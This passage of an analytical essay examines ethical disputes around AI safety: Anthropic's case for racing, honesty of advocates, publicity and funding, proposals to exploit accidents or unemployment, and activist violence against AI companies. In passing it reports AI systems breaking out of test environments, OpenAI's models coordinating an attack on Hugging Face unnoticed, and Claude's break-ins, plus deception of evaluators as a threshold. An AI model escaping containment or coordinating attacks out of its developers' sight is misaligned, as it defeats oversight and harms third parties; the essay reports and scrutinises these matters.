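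Publishing the conditions in advance would help. A company could say, for example, that it will stop training if its models deceive evaluators in more than a certain share of tests and it has found no remedy within three months. The first Responsible Scaling Policy tried to do something like this. Anthropic would answer that it had learned how poorly such thresholds can work, since its measurements often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed one. That is a good reason to rewrite a threshold, but a weaker reason to remove the obligation to stop.

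### When every company reasons this way

OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI to build it more carefully, Musk founded xAI partly because he distrusted OpenAI, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence. Each new company gave its founders a chance to do better but also added a competitor. According to Fortune, the departing researcher Jacob Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they assume no rival would be as responsible.

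They may be right about their rivals, but several companies believe they are the most responsible, and at most one can be. Suppose two companies are racing and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. Each thinks the other is more reckless, so each expects the risk to rise to 22 per cent if it drops out alone. If both stopped, the risk would be 2 per cent. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would make things worse, even though together they keep the risk ten times as high as it needs to be.

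So the claim that someone else will build it anyway may be true for each company and still be a poor excuse for them collectively. That doesn't mean one company should stop alone, which in this example would add two points of risk. The companies need an agreement that each can verify, so that neither has to trust the other's good intentions. Embedded evaluators would help with verification, and to that extent Amodei's September plan addresses the right problem.

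But Amodei also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the benefits of AI, thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first, and believes that companies can make it safe. He is therefore offering to slow down with others, but not to stop. Someone who justifies racing by saying that nobody can stop the race should at least want to stop it if that became possible. Amodei's defence is instead that the race is worth running carefully. That depends much more on his being right about how large the danger is than the claim that nobody can stop the race does.

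Nate Soares makes a similar point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because you believe you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him in September whether AI could kill all humans. In Soares's account, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

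Soares's standard is demanding, but it follows from Anthropic's own argument. A doctor who has to ration oxygen because the hospital is short of it may be blameless for her choices, but not if she spent the previous month telling the health minister that supplies were adequate. A weak federal bill or a reassuring letter to Congress therefore damages Anthropic's defence more than its computing deals do, because the deals are part of the race it says it cannot leave, while the bill and the letter affect whether anyone can end that race.

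An economic argument also favours a unilateral stop more than Anthropic admits. If a company closed a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars because its leaders feared extinction, governments around the world would notice. Some of its rivals' employees might follow. But the effect could fade in a month as competitors hired its engineers and bought its chips. No company has tried this, so Anthropic's confident belief that stopping would achieve nothing is a guess, though a reasonable one.

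### The rewards of believing it

Anthropic's staff also have a strong financial reason to find the case for taking part convincing. The company filed in October to sell shares to the public, and its employees own stock that could make many of them rich. An engineer who decides that Anthropic is making the world safer can keep a salary, colleagues and perhaps future shares and feel good about it, while deciding that it is making the world more dangerous means giving them up. Yudkowsky's warning about corrupted hardware applies best to this situation.

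Anthropic seems aware of the problem. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company's interviews include a question about putting the mission ahead of the future share price, and that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. The interview question can't do much, because applicants know which answer the company wants. The founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth reduces the ordinary temptation of money, but someone who plans to spend their wealth on saving the world still has a reason to want more of it.

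Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see his shares in it lose their value. He also negotiated the right to publish most of his writing without the company's approval. Fear may distort judgement as much as money does. Ivan Vendrov, a former employee who is mostly sympathetic to the company, recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him there three years earlier, and describes finding it everywhere in the San Francisco area that autumn (Vendrov, 2026, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*).

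None of this shows that the argument is wrong. People at MIRI have built careers on the opposite conclusion, and they would also find it painful to change their minds. But an employee who puts the chance of a horrible mistake at 25 per cent should ask what estimate they would give if they owned no shares. If the answer is 40 per cent, taking part lowers the risk only if a mistake would do less than one and a half times as much harm as success would do good. At 25 per cent, the limit is three times.

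### People who never agreed

Even if Anthropic's estimates are unbiased and it does reduce the risk, it still exposes 8 billion people to a danger that almost none of them have accepted. Defenders sometimes compare Anthropic to a surgeon who tries a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. An act that might kill someone can indeed be the best chance of saving them, but surgeons ask for consent first. A surgeon who operated on a stranger against his will would commit a crime even if the operation improved the stranger's odds of survival.

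Consent is not always possible, and people accept some risks they were never asked about. Governments keep nuclear weapons, which could kill hundreds of millions of people by accident, and few people think a country must disarm alone while its enemies stay armed. But voters in a democracy can remove their government, and they have no such power over a company. Carlsmith, who works for one, thinks private firms should never have the power to expose everyone alive to such a danger.

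Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the MisAnthropic Statement, has also criticised utilitarians at AI companies. Their reasoning differs most from other people's on consent. If Anthropic lowers the risk from 20 per cent to 19, a strict utilitarian counts 80 million expected lives saved and thinks nobody has a reason to complain. Someone who believes in side constraints would still object that Anthropic has helped to build something that may kill them, and would not accept the existence of worse companies as sufficient justification.

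A threshold deontologist who counts expected lives could accept Anthropic's conduct, but not one who requires knowing that taking part will probably prevent a catastrophe, since nobody at Anthropic claims to know that. Even a utilitarian has a practical reason to care about consent, because the public might see an error that a group of well-paid believers has missed.

A company that cannot ask 8 billion people for their consent can still give them truthful information, support institutions that would decide on their behalf, and leave them the power to say no. By that measure Anthropic's record is mixed. It publishes more about the dangers of its own products than most companies in any industry, and it backed California's law when its rivals did not. But it also offered Congress a draft bill under which the government would have had to win in court before it could stop a model. Taking part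 in the race without people's consent is easiest to defend when a company works to give them a way to stop it, so the draft bill was a worse mistake than Amodei's reply suggests.

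## Do advocates hide their views, exaggerate or exploit crises because of the stakes?

Voters cannot object to a danger unless someone describes it to them truthfully, and much of what they hear about AI comes from advocates who want to change the law. Critics accuse these advocates of understating their fears to seem respectable, overstating the evidence to alarm people, concealing who pays for or coordinates a campaign, and planning to exploit harm for political gain. An advocate can do one of these things without doing the others. Exaggeration and understatement need opposite remedies, since advice to tone things down would make understatement worse.

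### Softening the message

In October 2023 Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, published an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. He complained that many people in AI safety privately thought the race to superhuman AI should stop but publicly asked for milder measures, because they feared looking extreme and losing influence. He thought their silence made a stop less likely, because politicians rarely act on demands that nobody has put to them.

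The usual reply is that tact is not deceit. A lobbyist who wants a ban but asks for safety audits is still asking for something she wants. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour describes readers who told him that lies of omission are not lies. One pointed out that witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, which would be unnecessary if leaving things out already counted as lying. That is a fair point about the word "lie", but courts ask for the whole truth because selected true statements can mislead a jury as badly as a false one.

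Whether silence misleads depends on what the listener wants to know. Suppose a senator's aide meets ten safety researchers, seven of whom think the companies should stop, but all ten ask only for audits. Nobody has misled the aide if he asked which bill could pass this year, but if he asked what would make the country safe and they all answered "audits", seven of them lied. Most real meetings fall between these two cases, and the aide probably leaves believing that hardly any expert wants the companies to stop.

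Nate Soares of MIRI made a more practical argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). In his experience, listeners take the danger more seriously when a speaker states it plainly as a sensible concern than when the speaker seems embarrassed by it. He was not asking anyone to claim more certainty than they had. His evidence comes from his own conversations, though, and politicians who found him ridiculous may have been too polite to say so.

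Neither essay shows that people keep quiet because of the stakes. Alfour blames cowardice in the title, and people in every profession protect their reputations. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists had tended to underpredict the effects of warming, and suggested that scientific habits of restraint made them err "on the side of least drama". An AI researcher who writes "significant risks" when she means "we may all die" could have the same habits. The stakes are a better explanation if she says, as some people do, that speaking frankly would lose her the influence she needs to prevent a catastrophe.

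### Shaming the people who build AI

One reader of Soares's essay thought frankness about the risk was not enough. He wanted advocates to call the people who lead, fund and work for the leading AI companies evil, to shun them, and to welcome back those who blew the whistle on their employers. He argued that parents denounce anyone who threatens their children, so advocates who stay friendly with AI researchers make the public doubt that the threat is real. He also said a decade of polite conversation with the companies had achieved nothing.

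Other readers preferred to condemn the work rather than the worker, because someone who has been written off has little reason to change his mind. Another worried about being wrong, since an apology does not restore a ruined reputation. An alignment researcher at OpenAI objected to the whole discussion, which had drifted into comparisons with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. He said it made him less willing to engage with people who held such views, and that radicals often delay the success of their own causes. He has an interest in not being shunned, but such a campaign would also have to persuade people like him.

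Harsh condemnation is not dishonest if the speaker means it. Someone who thinks an engineer is helping to endanger everyone alive has good reason to tell him that his work is wrong. It is more troubling if advocates denounce people partly to convince the public that the danger is real, because that reason applies whether or not a particular engineer deserves it.

### Two disputed claims

In early 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that criticises the technology industry, told audiences that half of AI researchers thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. They asked whether listeners would board a plane if half its engineers gave similar odds of a crash.

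The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. About 4,300 researchers were invited and 738 responded, but only 162 answered that question, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people. The question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which people might survive. A broader question, about extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, produced a lower median answer of 5 per cent. The risk from all causes cannot be smaller than the risk from one of them, so these researchers' answers were not very stable.

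A larger survey the next year supported Harris and Raskin's claim better than the source they had used. Among 2,778 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. The claim was roughly right, but the evidence they had for it was much weaker than audiences would have guessed.

Campaigners often exaggerate even when they don't fear extinction. In the 1980s, American campaigners for missing children said that strangers abducted 50,000 children a year, when the FBI was investigating fewer than a hundred such cases. That was a far worse exaggeration, and most people would consider those campaigners just as sincere.

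Jacob Coxon made the other claim when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had also worked at OpenAI, so he was in a good position to know what his colleagues believed. Fortune reported that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies oversight of AI, backed him, and that Hubinger said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

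His colleagues' support for the date is weaker. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent covered the ten years to 2036, but the end of the decade is about 2030. "Could" is also vague, since one developer may mean a 1 per cent chance and another 50 per cent. So the two colleagues' support does not show that most developers expect the danger to arrive so soon.

Coxon also accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", which many people would take to mean that he had seen them cut corners. The day after his post, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what the pressure to race would do later, and thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. Someone willing to exaggerate for the cause could easily have hinted at secrets he couldn't discuss. Coxon's answer therefore counts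 in favour of his honesty, although the post reached far more people than the interview.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, although more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). His timing helped the post spread. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) connected the alarm with recent incidents in which AI systems broke out of their test environments, including the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models coordinated without their developers noticing. These incidents are better evidence of danger than any poll of researchers, because outsiders can examine what the systems did.

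Exaggeration could save thousands of lives if, for example, a disease modeller presented her worst case as the likely one and a frightened government locked down a week earlier. *Let the lie come into the world, even dominate the world*, an essay on the EA Forum, uses an example to show why such a lie is wrong even when it works. A man robs a bank, gives the money to a friend and tells her he won it at poker. She is richer, but he has taken away her chance to refuse stolen money. Similarly, a legislator who votes for a good bill because of an inflated figure has lost the chance to decide based on the real one. The essay adds that lying is a poor strategy "even on Machiavellian grounds", which seems right for public claims about AI, since well-funded opponents are looking for errors.

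### What the critics say

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the error is more basic than any wrong estimate. He calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. In his view, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and journalists defer to it. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god."

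Ball is right about that interview. A better question would have been how anyone arrives at 10 per cent instead of 1 or 40, since the number is a personal judgement. He is less convincing about where the story came from. He himself traces it through Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling AI.

Coxon anticipated the suspicion that he was advertising his employer. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" its valuation. That answer is incomplete, because he still owned shares in OpenAI, and their value could also rise if frightening talk makes AI look powerful and attracts investors. But he disclosed those shares himself, and he accused the company of gambling with people's lives, which someone trying to raise its share price would not usually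 do.

Matthew Petti raised a different objection in Reason, a libertarian magazine. He thinks fear of superintelligence leads regulators to give control of AI to an unaccountable monopoly, and that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of the knowledge and tools it needs to defend itself. This is a serious concern about licensing rules, which large companies can afford to follow but small ones often cannot. It is a weaker objection to groups such as PauseAI, which want the largest companies to stop first.

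Petti's article also has the fault he criticizes in others. He writes that Hubinger gave "his product" a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, but Hubinger was talking about AI in general. Petti also presents the happier ending of *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo, as the movement's idea of utopia. In that ending, a benevolent AI runs a world government. The forecasters had written that they were not recommending this ending and did not endorse many of the actions in it.

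Émile Torres makes a harsher accusation about what advocates leave unsaid. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres argues that the field traditionally aimed to do more than keep people alive. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence that would bring about a future of digital "posthumans", and Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes failing to reach such a future. Torres therefore calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist".

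Someone who hears "safe AI" on the radio would not guess any of this. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky published these hopes openly, under their own names, and many people who now want AI stopped have no interest in digital descendants. A campaigner who has such hopes would mislead the public only if she denied them.

### Who arranged the publicity?

Some preparation went into Coxon's resignation, although it looked spontaneous. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* describes how the Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive on it the day he posted. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) called him an "overnight sensation" and noted that he had a Wikipedia page by the next day.

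Two weeks later, the technology outlet Pirate Wires reported in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) that, according to unnamed sources, a public relations firm was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any third-party organisations. The firm, DEY., has many prominent AI safety clients. One source said that it had also booked Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. Torres, too, saw "what appears to be a coordinated effort".

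If the sources are right, the problem was the denial, because a 27-year-old getting calls from journalists around the world would ordinarily need help managing his schedule. Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal documents in 2021, also had a public relations firm, and an organisation funded by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar helped to pay for her support. Few people thought the documents were less genuine because of it.

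A false denial would be worse, because people might trust a lone worried employee more than the public face of a planned campaign. Whether Coxon's denial was false depends on exactly when he made it and what he meant. He could have told the truth on his first day and accepted DEY.'s help on his third. The claim about Soares is harder to explain that way, since it implies that the firm knew beforehand, but it comes from a single anonymous source. Pirate Wires also has a point of view. Its founder, Mike Solana, comes from Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

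There is no sign that Coxon or DEY. justified a false statement by citing the danger to humanity, so even on the worst reading the case does not meet the third part of the four-part test. A simpler explanation is that people who hire publicists rarely want to talk about them. Still, Coxon could have prevented most of the suspicion by saying in his first interview who was helping him and who was paying.

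In an episode from the other side of the debate, someone invented a journalist to question a critic, which is a much plainer deception than failing to mention a publicist. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode got an email from "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the email was odd because the article already had a title, the questions were loaded, and "Chen" offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, who investigated and concluded that AI had probably written it. The site had links to a public relations firm, but that does not prove that an AI company paid for it.

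### Fellowships and election money

Safety donors also fund people who advise the government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows with knowledge of AI and biosecurity in congressional offices and federal agencies, and pays many of their salaries. In October 2023 Politico reported that most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Critics thought the fellows would steer Congress's attention towards the risk of extinction and away from present harms such as discrimination. Horizon replied that it takes no position on legislation and that the offices choose their own fellows.

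Anybody could look up the grants, but a citizen who met a Horizon fellow in a senator's office would have had no reason to suspect that a foundation worried about extinction was paying the fellow. The practice is common in Washington, though. Politico found two months later that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of congressional AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Those companies had a more direct conflict of interest than Open Philanthropy did, because Congress was thinking of regulating them.

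The industry has so far spent more on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Meta had put about $65 million into its own committees by February 2026. On the other side, two former members of Congress founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards, and hoped to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, so the largest known donor on the "safety" side is also an AI company.

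Both camps use the same legal structures. Super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, have to name their donors, but "social welfare" non-profits usually don't. Leading the Future has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, and Anthropic gave money to a non-profit, Public First Action. Anthropic announced its gift, but Public First Action does not have to name its other donors.

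Political advertisements also do not always reveal what their donors care about. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts for immigration enforcement, although Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded the company.

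The worst known case of concealment on the safety side involves Sam Bankman-Fried's political donations. In 2022 he funded a committee that supported candidates in the name of pandemic prevention, and he gave openly to Democrats. FTX executives also donated Alameda's money in their own names, which was part of the campaign-finance offence to which Ryan Salame pleaded guilty. Bankman-Fried later told an interviewer that he had given about as much to Republicans but kept it "dark" because reporters would have been upset. He hid those donations to protect his image, so the case is better evidence of vanity than of concealment driven by fear for humanity.

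### Waiting for an accident

Some philosophers have asked whether advocates should allow some of the harm they warn about. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, sets out four ways humanity might survive AI. Progress may hit a technical barrier, or humanity may ban dangerous research. If neither happens, powerful systems may turn out to have harmless goals, or people may manage to detect and disable harmful systems.

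Cappelen and his co-authors argue that a ban needs wide public support, and that people are unlikely to support one until they have seen AI do serious harm. Engineers who prevent small accidents may therefore keep the public calm until an accident kills everyone. The paper suggests that it might be better to let small accidents happen and use them as warning shots to win support for a ban.

When the stakes are extreme, the arithmetic can make it tempting to allow an accident that might prompt a ban. If an accident killed 1,000 people but led to a ban that lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 8 million, it would be expected to save more lives than it took, even counting only people now alive. A safety engineer who accepted this reasoning could conclude that she ought to leave a fault unfixed.

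Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that the accident does real harm to its victims for a speculative benefit, since it may not lead to a ban and the ban may not have been necessary. They think Cappelen and his co-authors give no argument that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for such an uncertain benefit.

The plan might also fail. An accident has to be bad enough to unite the world but not so bad that it is too late to act, and nobody can arrange that. A company can present a smaller accident as a technical fault it has fixed, much as Anthropic played down Claude's break-ins in its letter to Congress. A system dangerous enough to threaten everyone might behave well until it was strong enough to win, in which case there would be no warning shot.

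The incidents of 2026 also showed that campaigners can use accidents without choosing to let them happen. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models changed what politicians were willing to discuss, even though OpenAI was not trying to start a movement.

### Anger over lost jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unemployment instead. If AI replaces workers quickly in many countries, unions and small businesses could unite behind a ban on frontier research, which would also protect humanity from extinction. Job losses are harder to explain away than an accident, and they affect people who would never join an AI safety group.

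The proposal depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear gradually, some workers find new ones, governments buy off the rest with small concessions, and people blame themselves for failing to retrain. In the short run, therefore, advocates might have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections or a universal basic income. The proposal states: "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion".

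They acknowledge that this is "ethically dubious" and list ways it could backfire. Unemployed experts might use AI to commit atrocities, angry voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and unstable countries might go to war. AI might also become dangerous before it has replaced enough workers, although they reply that investors will want profitable products first. They still think the plan is more defensible than waiting for accidents, because society normally allows firms to replace workers with machines, partly on the ground that nearly everyone benefits in the long run.

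That defence relies on long-run benefits to make the workers' losses acceptable, but the plan is meant to halt the technology before many of those benefits arrive. The workers would lose their jobs and might get little in return except a lower risk of extinction, and nobody had asked them whether they would accept that trade. The intention also differs from that of a firm that installs a machine. The firm does not need its former employees to suffer and would lose nothing if they found better jobs the next day, but that would set this plan back.

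Sterri and Skjelbred also argue that workers would be unlikely to trust organisers who had helped to put them out of work, so one part of the AI safety community would have to speed up automation while another built a coalition with the workers who lost their jobs. They leave open whether anyone could coordinate this without the public finding out and the plan defeating itself. The plan fails Christiano's test because it works only while the workers it harms don't know about it.

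Their paper is a strategic analysis that treats the AI safety community almost as a single agent, and there is no evidence that any group has adopted its plan. It is therefore weak evidence of how advocates behave. It does show that academics can reason carefully from the risk of extinction to a plan for withholding help from the unemployed.

### Using a crisis and wanting one

Reformers have long used disasters to win support for change. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers, many of whom could not escape because a door was locked. Frances Perkins, who saw the fire, spent the following years campaigning for factory safety laws and later became the US labour secretary. Few people would fault her for using the deaths to change the law. It would have been very different if she had known about the locked door a week earlier and kept quiet because a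 fire would help her win those laws.

An ordinary choice about money falls between those cases. Suppose an AI safety group can afford either to help companies fix small faults or to campaign for a treaty, and it chooses the treaty because it expects that to save more lives. Some accidents it could have prevented will happen, but the group does not want them. It would be glad if somebody else fixed the faults, even though its campaign might then attract less attention.

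The group begins to welcome a crisis when it counts the harm as a point in the plan's favour. Outsiders may not see this reasoning, but they can more easily observe how the group treats the victims. A group that cites mass unemployment in its speeches and also supports retraining and benefits is using a crisis. If it quietly lobbies against the benefits because financially secure people don't protest, it has begun to rely on people suffering.

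## Why did a few activists turn to violence, and how did the movement respond?

In November 2025 a co-founder of Stop AI disappeared after allegedly assaulting a colleague and giving up on nonviolence. Five months later, a young man who had posted on PauseAI's forum allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. Critics of AI safety had predicted something like this, because anyone who thinks a few companies may kill everybody could come to see an attack on them as self-defence. Neither group defended the man linked to it, and each had a rule against violence long before either incident.

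### What the groups allow

People use "protest" for anything from holding a sign to burning down a building. Someone who stands outside an AI company's office with a banner is protesting lawfully. If she sits in the doorway until police carry her away, and accepts the punishment, she is practising civil disobedience, which means openly breaking a law to make a political point. Smashing the office windows is property damage, and hitting a guard is violence against a person.

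PauseAI accepts only lawful protest. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), two of its members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow, and went on to found Stop AI. Stop AI accepts civil disobedience but forbids violence, including property damage, according to David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

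| Conduct | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful protest | Allowed | Allowed |
| Civil disobedience | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Damage to property | Forbidden, because it is illegal | Forbidden, as a form of violence |
| Violence against people | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Krueger agrees with Stop AI's broad definition of violence. He grants that harming people is much worse than harming things, but argues that a fire in an empty building can kill someone and that an owner who defends his property may start a fight. He also thinks the public will call arson violent whatever activists call it. He thinks graffiti seems too mild to count as violence.

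Reichstadter's protests show what Stop AI's rules permit. He went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Goldman reports that in December 2025 he was in jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. By then he was no longer in the group, though accounts differ on whether he left or was removed. Defying a court order is serious, but he had practised civil disobedience for years, including over abortion rights, so fear of AI did not make him more willing to break the law.

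### Sam Kirchner

Kirchner, who was 27, is the better test of whether fear of AI can wear down a commitment to nonviolence, because he had helped found a group that required it. In the week of 17 November 2025, Stop AI announced that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money. The member, Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, told The Atlantic that he went to hospital to be checked for a concussion after Kirchner punched him several times in the head.

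Hall said Kirchner apologised afterwards but was exasperated by the movement's slow progress. Hall remembered him saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." According to City Journal, Stop AI said Kirchner had wanted the money for a weapon, and that his statements made members fear he would use it against employees of AI companies.

Members met Kirchner on the day of the assault, and he agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They were still in touch with him on the evening of 20 November and didn't think he was an immediate threat. The next morning they found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. The group then warned security staff at the major AI companies and published a statement, which Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes at length. Krueger says he also phoned companies to warn them.

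On 21 November OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place. Goldman reports that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to several of its offices and "murder people". Police warned that he might be armed, according to Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed*, but Stop AI said it did not believe he had a weapon or the means to get one. One emergency call was about a man making threats near an OpenAI office, but City Journal noted that it was unclear whether he was Kirchner. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and there is no report that he attacked anyone at an AI company.

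If Hall's account is right, Kirchner fits the definition of norm relaxation better than anyone at FTX or OpenAI. He had publicly accepted a rule against violence and, by that account, gave it up because he thought nonviolence was not working fast enough against a danger he considered enormous. But the evidence comes almost entirely from colleagues who had fallen out with him and needed to distance themselves from him quickly. The one act of violence they describe was a fight over money with another activist. Kirchner has never given his side.

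Extinction may not have been his only fear either. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes a 2024 Stop AI press release in which he said he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced humans in scientific discovery and took over their jobs. That fear could make someone desperate even if he were sure everyone would survive.

### Daniel Moreno-Gama

Altman's house was attacked at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail that set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, they say, he went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, hit the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. No one was hurt at either place.

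Police found him with a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning". In it, he urged the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and admitted trying to kill Altman, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that one section was about "our impending extinction". He also wrote that if he was going to tell others to kill, he must "lead by example" to show he was sincere.

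Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. In the state case, he pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder, attempted arson and other charges, and faces 19 years to life if convicted (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). On 8 July the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which the prosecution must show that it has enough evidence for a trial.

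His public defender, Diamond Ward, blames a mental health crisis. She first told reporters that he was autistic and that the case was a "property crime, at best", according to PBS's *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. In July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which lets a judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time. His lawyers sought diversion in June, but ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that they had paused that effort by July.

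The diagnosis is stronger evidence than a lawyer's description, but it doesn't show what he was thinking on 10 April. Prosecutors call the attack targeted, and he does seem to have planned it. He had checked into a San Francisco hotel four days earlier, and a housekeeper later found a gun in a room registered to him. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were also looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him. Planning does not rule out psychosis, because a delusional person can still book a room and buy kerosene.

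### His tie to PauseAI

Some commentators online called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined the group's public Discord chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. He held no role, attended no events and got no support from the group. None of his messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him.

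On 3 December 2025 he posted a message that Goldman quotes: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Someone planning to write to his congressman could have posted the same words, and moderators could not ban everyone who sounded impatient. Holly Elmore, whose PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own channels, said she had no reason to think he had much to do with the group. Ward describes his activism more warmly, saying he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, which helps her argument that he was a peaceful man who fell ill.

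These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an open chat server has no clear membership. Calling him a PauseAI activist exaggerates his involvement, but he spent two years in a community that talked about extinction. PauseAI volunteered the embarrassing detail that after the attack a moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual with banned users, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

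Moreno-Gama cited the stakes in writing at the time, more explicitly than anyone at FTX or OpenAI did. It is much less clear that he ever had a rule against violence to relax. Months earlier, he had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, which suggests that he was already considering violence. If Ward is right about the psychosis, the case is also weak evidence of how fear of extinction affects people who are well.

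### Attacks with other motives

News reports often group these two cases with attacks that had different causes. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note that read "no data centers", according to Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026). People oppose data centres because of electricity bills, water and noise, and the note doesn't mention human extinction. Within two days of the firebombing, police arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's house, then released them pending investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

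Investigators have linked several killings between 2022 and 2025 to people in the Zizians, a small group whose members had once moved in the same Californian circles as AI safety researchers. Some of them had been intensely worried about AI, but the violence included an attack on a landlord who was trying to evict tenants and a shoot-out with border agents at a traffic stop. The established facts do not show that anyone committed the killings to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they should not be counted as violence for that cause.

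People have also attacked the owners of new technology to protect their livelihoods. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, shot and killed a mill owner in 1812. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites were not against technology itself and turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns.

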